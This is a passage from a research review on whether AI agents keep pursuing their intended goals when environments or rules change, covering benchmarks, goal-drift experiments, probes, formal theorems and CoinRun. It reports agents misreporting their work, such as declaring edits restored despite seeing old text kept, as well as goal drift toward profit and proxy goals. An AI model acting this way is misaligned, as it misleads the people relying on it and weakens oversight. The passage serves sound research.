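Every model did worse in the changed environments, by an average of 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points on the three benchmarks. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks did not always adapt better. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 under ordinary conditions but 12.8 points lower after the changes.

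The researchers chose the pairs to cover a range of difficulty, so these averages don't estimate how often a change in the real world would defeat an agent. GPT-5.5 also helped build the tasks, which complicates comparisons with it. The changes targeted its assumptions, but it also had to be able to solve every changed task. The other models usually encountered the changes, since between 90.7% and 98.4% of their runs used the affected file or tool.

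A changed task may also need more work than the original, which could lower scores even if the agent has no trouble adapting. But agents told about the change in advance still had to do the extra work, and they recovered a large part of the loss. The extra work can't explain that part, though it could explain some of the rest.

### Where the runs went wrong

On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5 also judged which stage each run reached. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was wrong in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 did so in 80.0%, but GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 55.3%.

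| Model | Runs that repeated a failed approach | Runs that ended right after a failed or partial step | Success after a diagnosis | Success after a new approach without a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8 | 14 | 96 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2 | 20 | 87 | 59 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.1 | 11 | 86 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.4 | 12 | 86 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8 | 21 | 65 | 22 |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.7 | 16 | 61 | 20 |
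| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.1 | 31 | 57 | 16 |

By these figures, more than four-fifths of GPT-5.5's failures and about two-thirds of Grok's occurred in runs where the model never identified the cause, so most of the failures look like failures of diagnosis. The judge had access to each run's pass or fail result, which may have influenced its labels, although its instructions required evidence from the run. Diagnosis and success may also be linked partly because some changes are easier both to identify and to fix.

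More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate in the changed environments rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 22.2% to 35.3%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort. The instruction was the same at every level, so these improvements suggest the agents lacked skill at handling the change rather than interest in the outcome.

Some changes cause no error message. In one task, the agent had to count the lines of a log file that contained certain words. The changed environment stored the file in a different text encoding, so ordinary searches found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious and repeated the search, but then reported that the words were absent. In a run of another task, GPT-5.5 built a web service and checked that the finished file existed, but never launched the service, which would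 have failed to start.

One run by Kimi-2.6 comes closest to showing a displaced goal. The agent had to restore lost edits to a website, including a biography that mentioned Stanford. Git, the program that tracks versions of the files, usually stops when two versions conflict and waits for a choice. In the changed environment, Git reused an old decision to keep the earlier biography and marked the conflict as resolved. The agent read the biography and recognised that Git had kept the old text, but still declared the edits restored. It accepted a resolved conflict, the usual sign of success, instead of the requested outcome. In another run, the same model compared the text with the request, saw that Stanford was missing, and restored the right version. A stable goal of resolving conflicts would not explain that run, so the agent in the first run probably failed to check the text against the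 request.

### Training on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on terminal tasks. With the standard method, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a task, and training favours the attempts that pass. A second method, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. The table shows success on held-out tasks from Endless Terminals.

| Training | Ordinary (%) | Changed (%) | Changed as a share of ordinary (%) |
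|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 20 |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 20 |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks only | 68.7 | 26.3 | 38 |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks plus changed versions of other tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 49 |
| GRPO, the same tasks in both versions | 59.8 | 29.5 | 49 |
| The same, with a stated purpose for each command | 64.3 | 37.9 | 59 |

After GRPO on ordinary tasks, the gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points, though the model kept the same share of its ordinary performance in the changed environments as before. The usual approach always worked during this training, so there was little reward for checking whether it still did. ECHO did considerably better in the changed environments without training on any of them. Perhaps learning to predict the terminal's output made unexpected output easier to notice, but the researchers didn't test this.

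Including changed tasks in training helped most. AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the kinds of changes it typically makes. On TB-Lite, training on both the original and changed versions raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

In the last row of the table, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The researchers also tried rewarding this behaviour directly, in one version by giving extra reward when the model tried a new fix after a failure it had labelled as needing diagnosis or revision. The model then diagnosed or revised soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but its rate of failed commands rose from 17.0% to 41.2% and its success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%.

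### Rules that change during the task

AGNI makes each change before the agent starts, whereas *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes a hidden rule partway through, without notice, after the agent has had a chance to learn it. The agent handles a series of cases in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing, and for each one chooses one of four actions, ranging from mildest to strongest. The rule determines the best action from a few features of the case. When the rule changes, one of these features stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third starts to count in the opposite direction.

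Suppose the agent decides how strictly to review bank transfers and, under the original rule, large transfers and new accounts need stricter review. After the change, large transfers might need a milder review, and the time of day might matter instead of the account's age. The assignment is still to choose the best action. The agent can invent test cases at any time and see how well each action would do, and it receives its scores on the real cases.

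In the table, calibrated accuracy gives partial credit for nearly optimal actions and scores random choice as 0 and perfect choice as 100. Change recognition measures how accurately the agent described what had changed.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Test cases per episode | Change recognition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
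| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 13 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 8 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3 |

The unannounced change accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. The eight models averaged about 37 points, and removing the change raised the average by 6.2. DeepSeek gained 14.7 points, while GPT-6-Sol barely improved. Keeping the change but letting the agents still see the completed cases raised the average by 9.4 points. Many of the agents hadn't learned the first rule well enough for replacing it to make much difference.

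These are failures of learning and diagnosis. Researchers would have to look for agents that described the new rule correctly but still chose actions by the old one to find a displaced goal in this benchmark. The benchmark collects both the descriptions and the choices, so they could make this comparison.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid puzzle with hidden rules and conditions that change during play. The player sees a 5 × 5 window of the grid and must collect three key fragments, then leave through a door. Some tiles have an undisclosed effect. If the player's energy is high, such a tile produces a key fragment half the time. If energy is low and there is a hazard next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard too. The "weather" changes every 25 steps and affects how reliably moves work. The player is also teleported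 every 50 steps, and its abilities get worse at step 100.

With all of these changes active, the four leading models, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, succeeded in 34–50% of episodes on the smallest grid and 26–38% on the largest. A fifth model, Qwen3, won once in 150 episodes. The main comparison has no version without the changes, so we can't tell how much they lowered these scores. On the smallest grid, the leading models' wins took between 23 and 43 steps on average, so a typical win came before the first teleport and after at most one change in the weather. Chance also affects the results, because the grid starts with only two loose key fragments by default, and a player who tries a special tile at the right moment may still get nothing.

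The leading models mostly scanned their surroundings or uncovered hidden cells early in an episode. Later they did so much less and relied on moving around, although the researchers had warned them in the prompt that the world could change. This suggests that the models treated exploration as a stage to finish rather than something to resume after a change. Scanning and uncovering cells use energy, though, so doing less of both later may be sensible.

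Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that some models inferred unstated goals of using few steps and earning a high score. The evidence is weak because they averaged steps and scores over successful episodes only. GPT-5 mini used the fewest steps, but on the two smaller grids it also won less often than the other leading models. Its step count may be low because the episodes it won were shorter and easier.

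### A key without a door

In the tests described so far, an agent that failed may not have known what had changed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) largely avoids this problem by showing the agent the whole grid at every step. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, moves one square at a time and has to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The researchers explain in the prompt that a key opens a locked door and that the agent picks up the key by stepping on it.

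The experiment used three kinds of grid. In the first, a locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent needs the key. The second has a key but no door. In the third, two equally short paths lead to the goal, and a useless key lies on one of them. For comparison, the experiment also included the third kind without the key. The table shows percentages.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Moves that were optimal | Collected the key |
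|---|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Key, no door | 98.9 | 97.2 | 17.0 |
| Two paths, key on one | 71.4 | 76.0 | 67.3 |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5 | 74.3 | – |

Removing the door made the key useless, but the agent still collected it in 17% of runs. Three quarters of the agent's non-optimal moves went toward the key. Only about 3% of all moves were non-optimal, so about one move in 50 was a detour toward the key. The researchers don't report results for a matching grid without a key for this layout, so some of those moves might have gone in the same direction without the key.

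In the runs without a door, the agent left the key behind 83% of the time and reached the goal square in almost all of them. It was clearly able to collect the key, since it did so every time a door required it. An agent whose goal was to collect the key should have done so in nearly every run. The key was a distraction, and the agent still had the goal of reaching the square.

When the two paths are equally short, collecting the key doesn't make the agent's route any longer. An agent that cares only about reaching the goal could still use the key to break the tie, so the 67.3% is evidence that the agent preferred one path, but not that it gave up anything for the key. If it had no preference, we would expect about 50%. The percentages are consistent with 98 usable pairs of runs, with the key collected in 66, which would be unlikely by chance. A better baseline than 50% would be how often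 the agent took the same path when no key was there, but the researchers don't report this.

They report that the squares visited with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average, and attribute the differences to the key. But the model chooses its moves partly at random and has two good paths, so two runs without the key would often differ too. The lower success rate with the key is also weak evidence of harm, because the difference amounts to four runs across 98 pairs.

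The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games in its training text. The prompt could also be responsible. It includes a section on keys and doors, a worked example that contains both, and a line at every step about whether the agent is carrying a key, so an agent might reasonably treat the key as important. Replacing the key with an object that has no such associations, or leaving out the explanation of keys and doors, would help separate the two causes.

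### What the internal map adds

The same study examined what the model represents internally while it navigates. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's internal activity whether the square at a given pair of coordinates held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

Before the model began its written reasoning, the best probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but often missed walls. After the reasoning, this probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model apparently keeps a rough map of the grid, then shifts toward representing its next move.

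This matters for judging goals because a move that looks wrong on the real grid may be right on the agent's own map. On average, 57.9% of the non-optimal moves were optimal on the map decoded by the probe. The researchers conclude that many errors come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but one or two of the four possible moves are usually optimal on any map, so many errors would also look optimal on a randomly wrong map. The agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded map, which suggests that the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid.

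A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. To check this, the researchers copied internal activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 trials, while copying all layers always did. The information that guides the move therefore seems to be spread across many layers, and the study doesn't establish that the decoded map controls the agent.

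We also learn little about the distraction from the probes, because the researchers used them on grids without keys. They could apply the probes to the grids with a useless key and check whether the key's square is classified as a goal. If this happened mainly in runs where the agent made a detour, the model might briefly be treating the key as something to reach. If the probes still clearly identified the goal square and did not classify the key's square as a goal, the distraction would more likely come from how the model chooses moves.

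### A temporary goal that outlasts its purpose

An agent may find it harder to abandon a subgoal if it was told to pursue it and has done so for a long time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* with a simulated investment fund. The agent's main goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The researchers told it to maximise profits first, until the fund reached a certain size, then return to the main goal and sell its high-emission stocks. Nobody told the agent when the fund reached that size, so it had to check for itself.

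The researchers compared each agent with one that had pursued low emissions from the start. Let φ be the share of the available money that an agent invests in low-emission stocks, and ψ the share of its final holdings in high-emission stocks. The two measures of drift are

drift through action = φ_baseline − φ_test,

drift through inaction = ψ_test − ψ_baseline,

with negative values counted as zero. For example, if the baseline agent puts 80% of its money into low-emission stocks and the tested agent puts in 60%, the drift through action is 0.2.

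The four models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and it drifted only slightly through inaction after 64 trading quarters of seeking profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually bought the right stocks after the switch, but the longer the profit phase, the more of the old stocks it left unsold. Haiku's purchases show that it had returned to the main goal, so the unsold stocks look more like unfinished work than a sign that profit-seeking had displaced that goal.

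GPT-4o mini is a better candidate. When the researchers asked the agents at the end to state their goal, GPT-4o mini's answer was closer to profit than to low emissions in a large majority of runs, while Sonnet's never was. But those runs also included emails and news articles that pressed the agent to pursue profit, so the answers may reflect the messages rather than the old subgoal. Some of these agents may also have failed to notice that the fund had reached its target, which would be a failure of diagnosis.

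Arike and colleagues also tested why drift grew with the length of the profit phase. When they replaced that phase with a single message of the same length, drift fell sharply for nearly all the models, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. They then replaced the agent's past replies with a meaningless sentence. The more of these replies the history contained, the worse the agents did at returning to their assigned goal. Copying earlier replies can therefore produce a high drift score without the agent having acquired a new goal. Such copying probably explains much of the drift after the profit phase too, though the evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations between the two tests were not statistically significant.

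## Theory: when behaviour reveals an agent's goal

A test can show whether an agent still pursues a goal only if the goal is still defined in the changed world. De Blanc studied what happens when it isn't. An agent plans with a model of the world, or ontology, that contains the world's possible states. Its programmer specifies a goal as a utility function U, which scores each state. If the agent later adopts a better model with different states, U has no scores for them, and the agent can't plan until it has redefined U for the new states.

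In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its goal depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the agent's new model at all.

### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's remedy is a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. The agent scores a new state s by translating it back:

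U_new(s) = U(φ(s)).

If φ gives several old states with different probabilities, the agent averages their scores, weighted by probability. De Blanc looks for a φ, and a second map in the other direction, that let each model stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate a state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also make the same predictions about what the agent will see.

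He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five cells. The best of ten computer searches matched them like this:

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |

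The fifth cell gets the full score, as most people would expect. But if the goal had been to stand in the third cell of the old corridor, the same map would give the new fourth cell a score of 1 and the new third cell about 0.5. It's much less clear that the programmer would have wanted this.

A programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. In a kitchen, the goal might be a high thermometer reading. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the inputs are only a proxy for what the programmer wants, and the agent may manipulate them, for example by heating the thermometer and leaving the soup cold.

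### Altered physics usually leaves the goal intact

Altered physics doesn't create an ontological crisis by itself. When the stove cools and the refrigerator heats, soup still has a temperature and "hot soup" still refers to the same states, so the agent can keep its goal and only needs a new plan. If we instead removed temperature from the world's description, no state would count as hot soup, and even the experimenter couldn't tell whether the agent had succeeded. In an intermediate case, where we replaced temperature with the average energy of molecules, the goal would need translating, but there is an obvious way to do it.

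Most existing test worlds, including the altered survival games and command-line tasks, change how things behave but not the terms in which the goal is stated. *ULTRADISCOVERY* comes closer to a change of ontology, because several objects can turn out to be one individual. But the agent's task is to explain the world, and that task doesn't depend on how many individuals there are.

Applying de Blanc's method to a world where only the dynamics have changed could change the agent's goal. Suppose a kitchen has two states, hot soup and cold soup, and the agent's goal is hot soup, but it can't sense heat. In the old model the stove leads to hot soup and the refrigerator to cold, and in the new model it's the other way round. The two models match perfectly if φ pairs new cold soup with old hot soup, and new hot soup with old cold soup. The agent would then give cold soup the full score, because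 the stove now produces it. If the agent could sense heat, this map would fit less well, because the method also requires the models to agree about what the agent senses. De Blanc designed the method for two models of the same reality, so this isn't a fair objection to it, but it does show why an agent in a changed-rule test should be able to observe the outcome.

### Devaluing the outcome

Psychologists face a similar problem with rats. A rat may press a food lever to get the food or out of habit. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* sets out the classical criteria for a goal-directed action, which must depend on both the current value of its outcome and the causal link between the action and that outcome. Researchers test these two criteria separately.

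Outcome devaluation tests the first. In the kind of experiment that *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter lets it fill up on one of the two foods, then offers the lever and chain without delivering any food. A goal-directed rat now does less of the action that earned the food it no longer wants, while a habitual rat keeps doing it as often as before. If the experimenter delivered food during the test, the rat could change its behaviour by learning from the results.

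Rats tend to look goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training, according to *Predictive representations* (2024). The effect is less certain in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people through very long training.

A human version of the test would be easy to turn into text. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants tilt a vending machine left or right to get one of two outcomes. Once they have correctly answered six questions in a row about which tilt produces which outcome, the experimenter tells them that one outcome is worth fewer credits. They then choose between the tilts without seeing any results. A language-model agent could learn that one bell brings soup and another brings tea, read that soup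 is now worthless, and then choose between the bells without being told what arrives.

The experimenter should also check that the agent no longer values the soup, for example by offering it soup or tea directly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the devaluation didn't work.

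An agent that stops ringing for soup may only be obeying the latest sentence in its prompt. Schulz and Scheuber propose a more demanding design. Researchers train one copy of an agent briefly through rewards and an identical copy at length. They then either tell the agent that an outcome is worthless or, without comment, set its reward to zero in a separate phase. The test gives no feedback, and a further check asks which action earns which outcome. The design is meant to compare two theories of compulsive behaviour, which make different predictions about an agent that keeps working for a worthless outcome:

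| Theory | Does it take long training? | Does the agent know what each action earns? | What happens if researchers silence the link from cue to action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | No | Poorly | It keeps responding |
| Excess habit | Yes | Yes | It stops |

Habitual behaviour is harder to interpret in a language model than in a rat, because the model's training text describes how habits work. The model may act habitually because that is how such a text would continue. Schulz and Scheuber suggest describing the agent's training history to a copy that hasn't been through that training. If the copy behaves the same way, the agent's behaviour isn't evidence that the training created a habit. They regard the silencing test as the most informative, but it is possible only if researchers can separate the habitual and goal-directed parts of the agent.

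Devaluation can't distinguish habit from a misplaced goal. An agent whose goal is to have soup on the stove has no reason to stop when hot soup loses its value, so it carries on just as an agent acting from habit would.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation keeps the outcome valuable but makes the action unnecessary. In *Controlling one's world*, marmosets learned two actions that each earned a different juice. The researchers then gave them one of the juices for free as well. They counted a marmoset as goal-directed if it did less of the action that earned the free juice.

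For hot soup, we can write the contingency as

C = P(hot soup | stove) − P(hot soup | no stove).

In a kitchen where only the stove heats, C is 1 − 0 = 1. If a heated counter warms every pot, C is 1 − 1 = 0. If the appliances are swapped, so that the refrigerator heats and the stove does not, and the refrigerator is the alternative to the stove, C is 0 − 1 = −1. This changed-rule test goes further than ordinary degradation, because the usual means now prevents the outcome.

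To run the heated-counter version, an experimenter could let the agent watch several pots warm up on the counter and then ask it for hot soup. Carrying a pot to the stove should have a disadvantage, such as adding steps in a task that asks for as few as possible. Otherwise the agent has no reason to avoid the stove, just as the navigating agent had no reason to avoid the path with the useless key.

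*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* explains that goal-directed action combines knowledge of what an action causes with the value of the outcome. Such action can fail because either is missing or because the agent doesn't combine them. An agent might know that the refrigerator heats food and the stove doesn't, choose hot soup over cold when offered both, and still use the stove. It would then be failing to combine what it knows with what it values, unless the stove served some other goal.

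Habits can also look like goals. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained a neural network with two pathways to navigate to whichever of two destinations a cue indicated. The cue indicated one destination more often than the other. When they removed the pathway that used the cue, the agent went to the more frequent destination wherever it started. The remaining pathway had learned to ignore the cue and encoded only frequent behaviour, though an observer might conclude that reaching this destination was the agent's goal.

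### What competence implies about knowledge

Under some conditions, an agent's success shows that it must know how its world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that can achieve many different goals. They make three main assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules stay fixed, the agent sees the whole state, and it can get from any state to any other.
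- The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. An observer who knows how the agent would act for each goal can then estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

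If P is 0.5, n is 51 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could (δ = 0.5), the limit rises to about 0.14. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a lot about its world if it can pursue long sequences of subgoals.

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Its action shows which goal the agent is more likely to achieve, and a series of such choices narrows down P. This doesn't work for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour by such an agent reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

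The theorem doesn't apply directly to the soup task, because the rules of the kitchen change, the agent may not see everything, and heating soup is a single goal. An agent that achieved many goals that each take many steps in the changed kitchen would have to know the new rules, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this knowledge to plan.

The theorem also assumes the agent's goals are known. Working out a goal from behaviour is a different problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, and it requires knowing the rules of the environment. Richens and colleagues note that even then, one can fully determine the goal only from optimal behaviour in several environments. This is a good reason to use changed-rule worlds, since each new set of rules provides another environment.

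### Goals that training doesn't separate

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines when training can't separate two goals. A set of training environments has goal-environment ambiguity if both goals have the same optimal policies in every environment. For example, the goals "the soup is hot" and "the soup has been on the stove" are ambiguous in kitchens where only the stove can heat soup, assuming the soup stays hot.

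They then prove that ambiguous training can produce goal misgeneralisation. The proof assumes that training may produce any agent that acts optimally in the training environments, and that the two goals lead to very different results in some other environment. Training could therefore produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal there. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and real training methods may favour one goal over the other. The definition is also strict, since it requires the agent to act optimally for the wrong goal in the new environment.

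Adding a microwave to the training kitchens would remove the ambiguity, because microwaving the soup achieves only one of the two goals. But this might not help much, because an agent that wanted soup on the stove would still earn full reward as long as the stove heats. Penalising that goal would require training kitchens where the stove doesn't work.

The paper is mainly about honesty. An agent trained on correct feedback may learn to give the answers its evaluator would accept, which differ from honest answers when the evaluator can't see the truth. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address de Blanc's problem.

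### Beliefs that behaviour leaves open

We sometimes cannot predict what an agent will do under new rules, even if we know its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The AI aims to help as many patients as possible and knows exactly how well each treatment works in the patients it has seen. The percentages below follow from the paper's example.

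| Patients | Share of patients | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Other | 60% | 33% | 33% |

Suppose the AI now has to treat people who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. These patients may respond differently from people who already had good blood pressure, so B may not be the better treatment, even though it looks like the obvious choice. The AI's experience isn't enough to determine how they would respond. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that both fit all the data. In one, A would work for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. We don't know which model the AI has learned, so we can't predict its choice.

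They also prove exactly when a choice can be ruled out. In this simple case, we can rule out A if B's worst possible result is better than A's best possible result:

P(good pressure and B works) > P(good pressure and A works) + 1 − P(good pressure).

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so we can't rule out A. If 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and the other two probabilities were 0.8 for B and 0.3 for A, the right side would be 0.4 and we could rule out A. Prediction is therefore easier when the new condition was already common in training.

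Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, no choice can be ruled out. The agent's first action is therefore very weak evidence about its goal in tests like those in *Mars*, which announce a change without stating it. Observations of the new world can narrow the possibilities, as can knowing how the agent behaves in several worlds.

These results assume that the agent acts optimally given its beliefs and that we know its goal. If the agent has adopted a proxy goal and we don't know how it relates to the intended one, the results don't constrain its behaviour in other situations. If we know the two goals are closely related, the results constrain it only weakly. In the medical example, an AI pursuing the intended goal could believe B to be at most 40 percentage points worse than A. If it instead pursues a proxy that holds at least 90% of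 the time when the patient is healthy, that limit rises to 64 points.

In changed-rule tests, this is a formal reason to measure an agent's beliefs separately, for example with a comprehension check.

### Goal-directedness relative to capability

An agent can also fail because it lacks the skill to carry out its plan. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's result with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

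GD = (R − R_random) / (R_full − R_random).

R is the agent's average result, R_random is the result of random actions, and R_full is the estimated result if the agent fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent fully used its abilities, and a score of 0 means it did no better than random.

In one task, the agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. To estimate R_full, the researchers first have the agent find one block's height in a separate task. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it made errors of the same size for every block and always picked the two that seemed tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17.2 cm and the agent's real towers 16.1 cm. The agent's score is (16.1 − 15) / (17.2 − 15) = 0.5, so it achieved half of the improvement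 over random towers that its measuring skill allowed.

All the models measured each block fewer times when they had to build something than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Both scored very high on it when planning and building two towers, although neither did the task perfectly. Encouraging the model to "really go for it" helped, but still left it well short of full goal-directedness. Developers have since replaced these models.

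If the model doesn't understand how the smaller tasks fit together, a low score may reflect poor planning. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Training a model to give short answers might make it stop measuring early, which Everitt and colleagues would count as low goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* controls for capability in another way, by altering a grid without making it harder and checking whether the agent's behaviour stays the same.

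### Scoring a hundred kitchen runs

Suppose an experimenter runs the same agent 100 times in the kitchen with swapped appliances, and asks each time which appliance will heat the soup. The agent answers correctly in 80 runs. These invented results cover only those 80:

| Result | Runs | Share of the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Heats the soup by the new route | 60 | 75% |
| Uses the old means | 15 | 18.75% |
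| Does neither | 5 | 6.25% |

The conditional success rate is 60/80 = 75%, and the rate of old-means use is 15/80 = 18.75%. With only 80 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the old-means rate is roughly 12% to 29%.

Ignorance of the rule could still explain some of the 15 runs, because an agent guessing at random between the two appliances would be right half the time. If all 20 wrong answers were guesses, we would expect about 20 lucky correct answers as well, more than enough to account for the 15. But an agent that had missed the new rule would probably say "the stove", in which case few of the correct answers would be luck. More questions, such as which appliance would melt ice, would help settle this.

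Asking the question beforehand may remind the agent of the rule. If the experimenter asks afterwards, the agent may already have learned from the cold soup. With a language model, the experimenter can avoid both problems by copying the conversation and asking the question only in the copy.

The agent may also have trouble using the refrigerator. Suppose that, when told exactly what to do, it heats the soup there 90% of the time. We would then expect 72 successes in the 80 runs. If random actions never succeed, its goal-directedness score is 60/72, or about 0.83. In some of the 15 runs, the agent may have tried the refrigerator, failed and gone back to the stove, so the experimenter should record which appliance it used first.

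Habit or a misplaced goal could explain the rest. A stable goal of putting soup on the stove is unlikely, because an agent with that goal would have used the stove in nearly all 80 runs. An occasional habit would explain the results better. If the prompts differed between runs, the experimenter should check whether the 15 runs had similar wording, since some prompts might make the agent pursue a different goal.

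The 60 successes also have more than one explanation. The agent may have used the refrigerator only because the prompt drew attention to it by stating that it now heats. The experimenter could test this by asking for cold soup in the same kitchen. An agent that acts for the outcome should then put the soup on the stove.

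## Agents trained toward a goal and then moved to a changed world

Researchers have to infer a trained goal from the agent's behaviour, because it isn't written in a prompt as an instructed goal is. They can train the agent in a world where two goals always earn the same reward, then change the world so that the goals require different behaviour and see which one the agent pursues. Most of this work uses small neural networks trained from scratch on games and mazes, so it's only indirect evidence about language models.

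### How reward can train a stand-in

In kitchens where the stove is the only source of heat, the goals "leave the soup on the stove" and "make the soup hot" always earn the same reward, so the first can replace the second. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues say they think goal misgeneralisation requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work elsewhere, because otherwise it will memorise sequences of actions and fail in a new setting. There must also be a stand-in goal that correlates with the reward in training but not in the new setting. These conditions don't guarantee that the agent learns the stand-in. They expect that to happen more often when the stand-in depends on simpler features or when the agent achieves it more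 often than the real goal. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about food and love.

### The coin in CoinRun

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still skilfully reached the end but generally ignored the coin.

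The agent still collected many coins because they lay in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, we might have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin more than half the time.

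The agent's goal could also have been to reach the end wall, since the coin had always been beside it. To test this, Langosco and colleagues changed a rule of the game so that the agent could pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped or come back.

The agent contained a second network, the critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The critic had therefore learned to associate the wall with reward, while another part of the agent had learned to move right. Researchers who measured only the critic's estimates would predict the wrong behaviour.

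Moving right is so simple that we could also call it a habit. An agent that has learned to jump over obstacles and otherwise press "right" doesn't need to represent any destination. It's harder to explain the results in mazes this way, because the route to a given corner is different in each one. Langosco and colleagues ran three such experiments:

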